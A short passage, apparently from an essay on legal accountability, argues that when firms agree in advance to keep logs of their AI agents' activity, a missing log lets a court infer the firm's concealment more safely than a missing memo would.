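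Firm A would still have a motive to keep no log, since the log may be the best evidence against it. But everyone would know that the agent could have produced one. If the firms had agreed in advance to keep logs, a missing log would have few innocent explanations. A court could then infer concealment from it far more safely than from a missing memo, which may never have existed.
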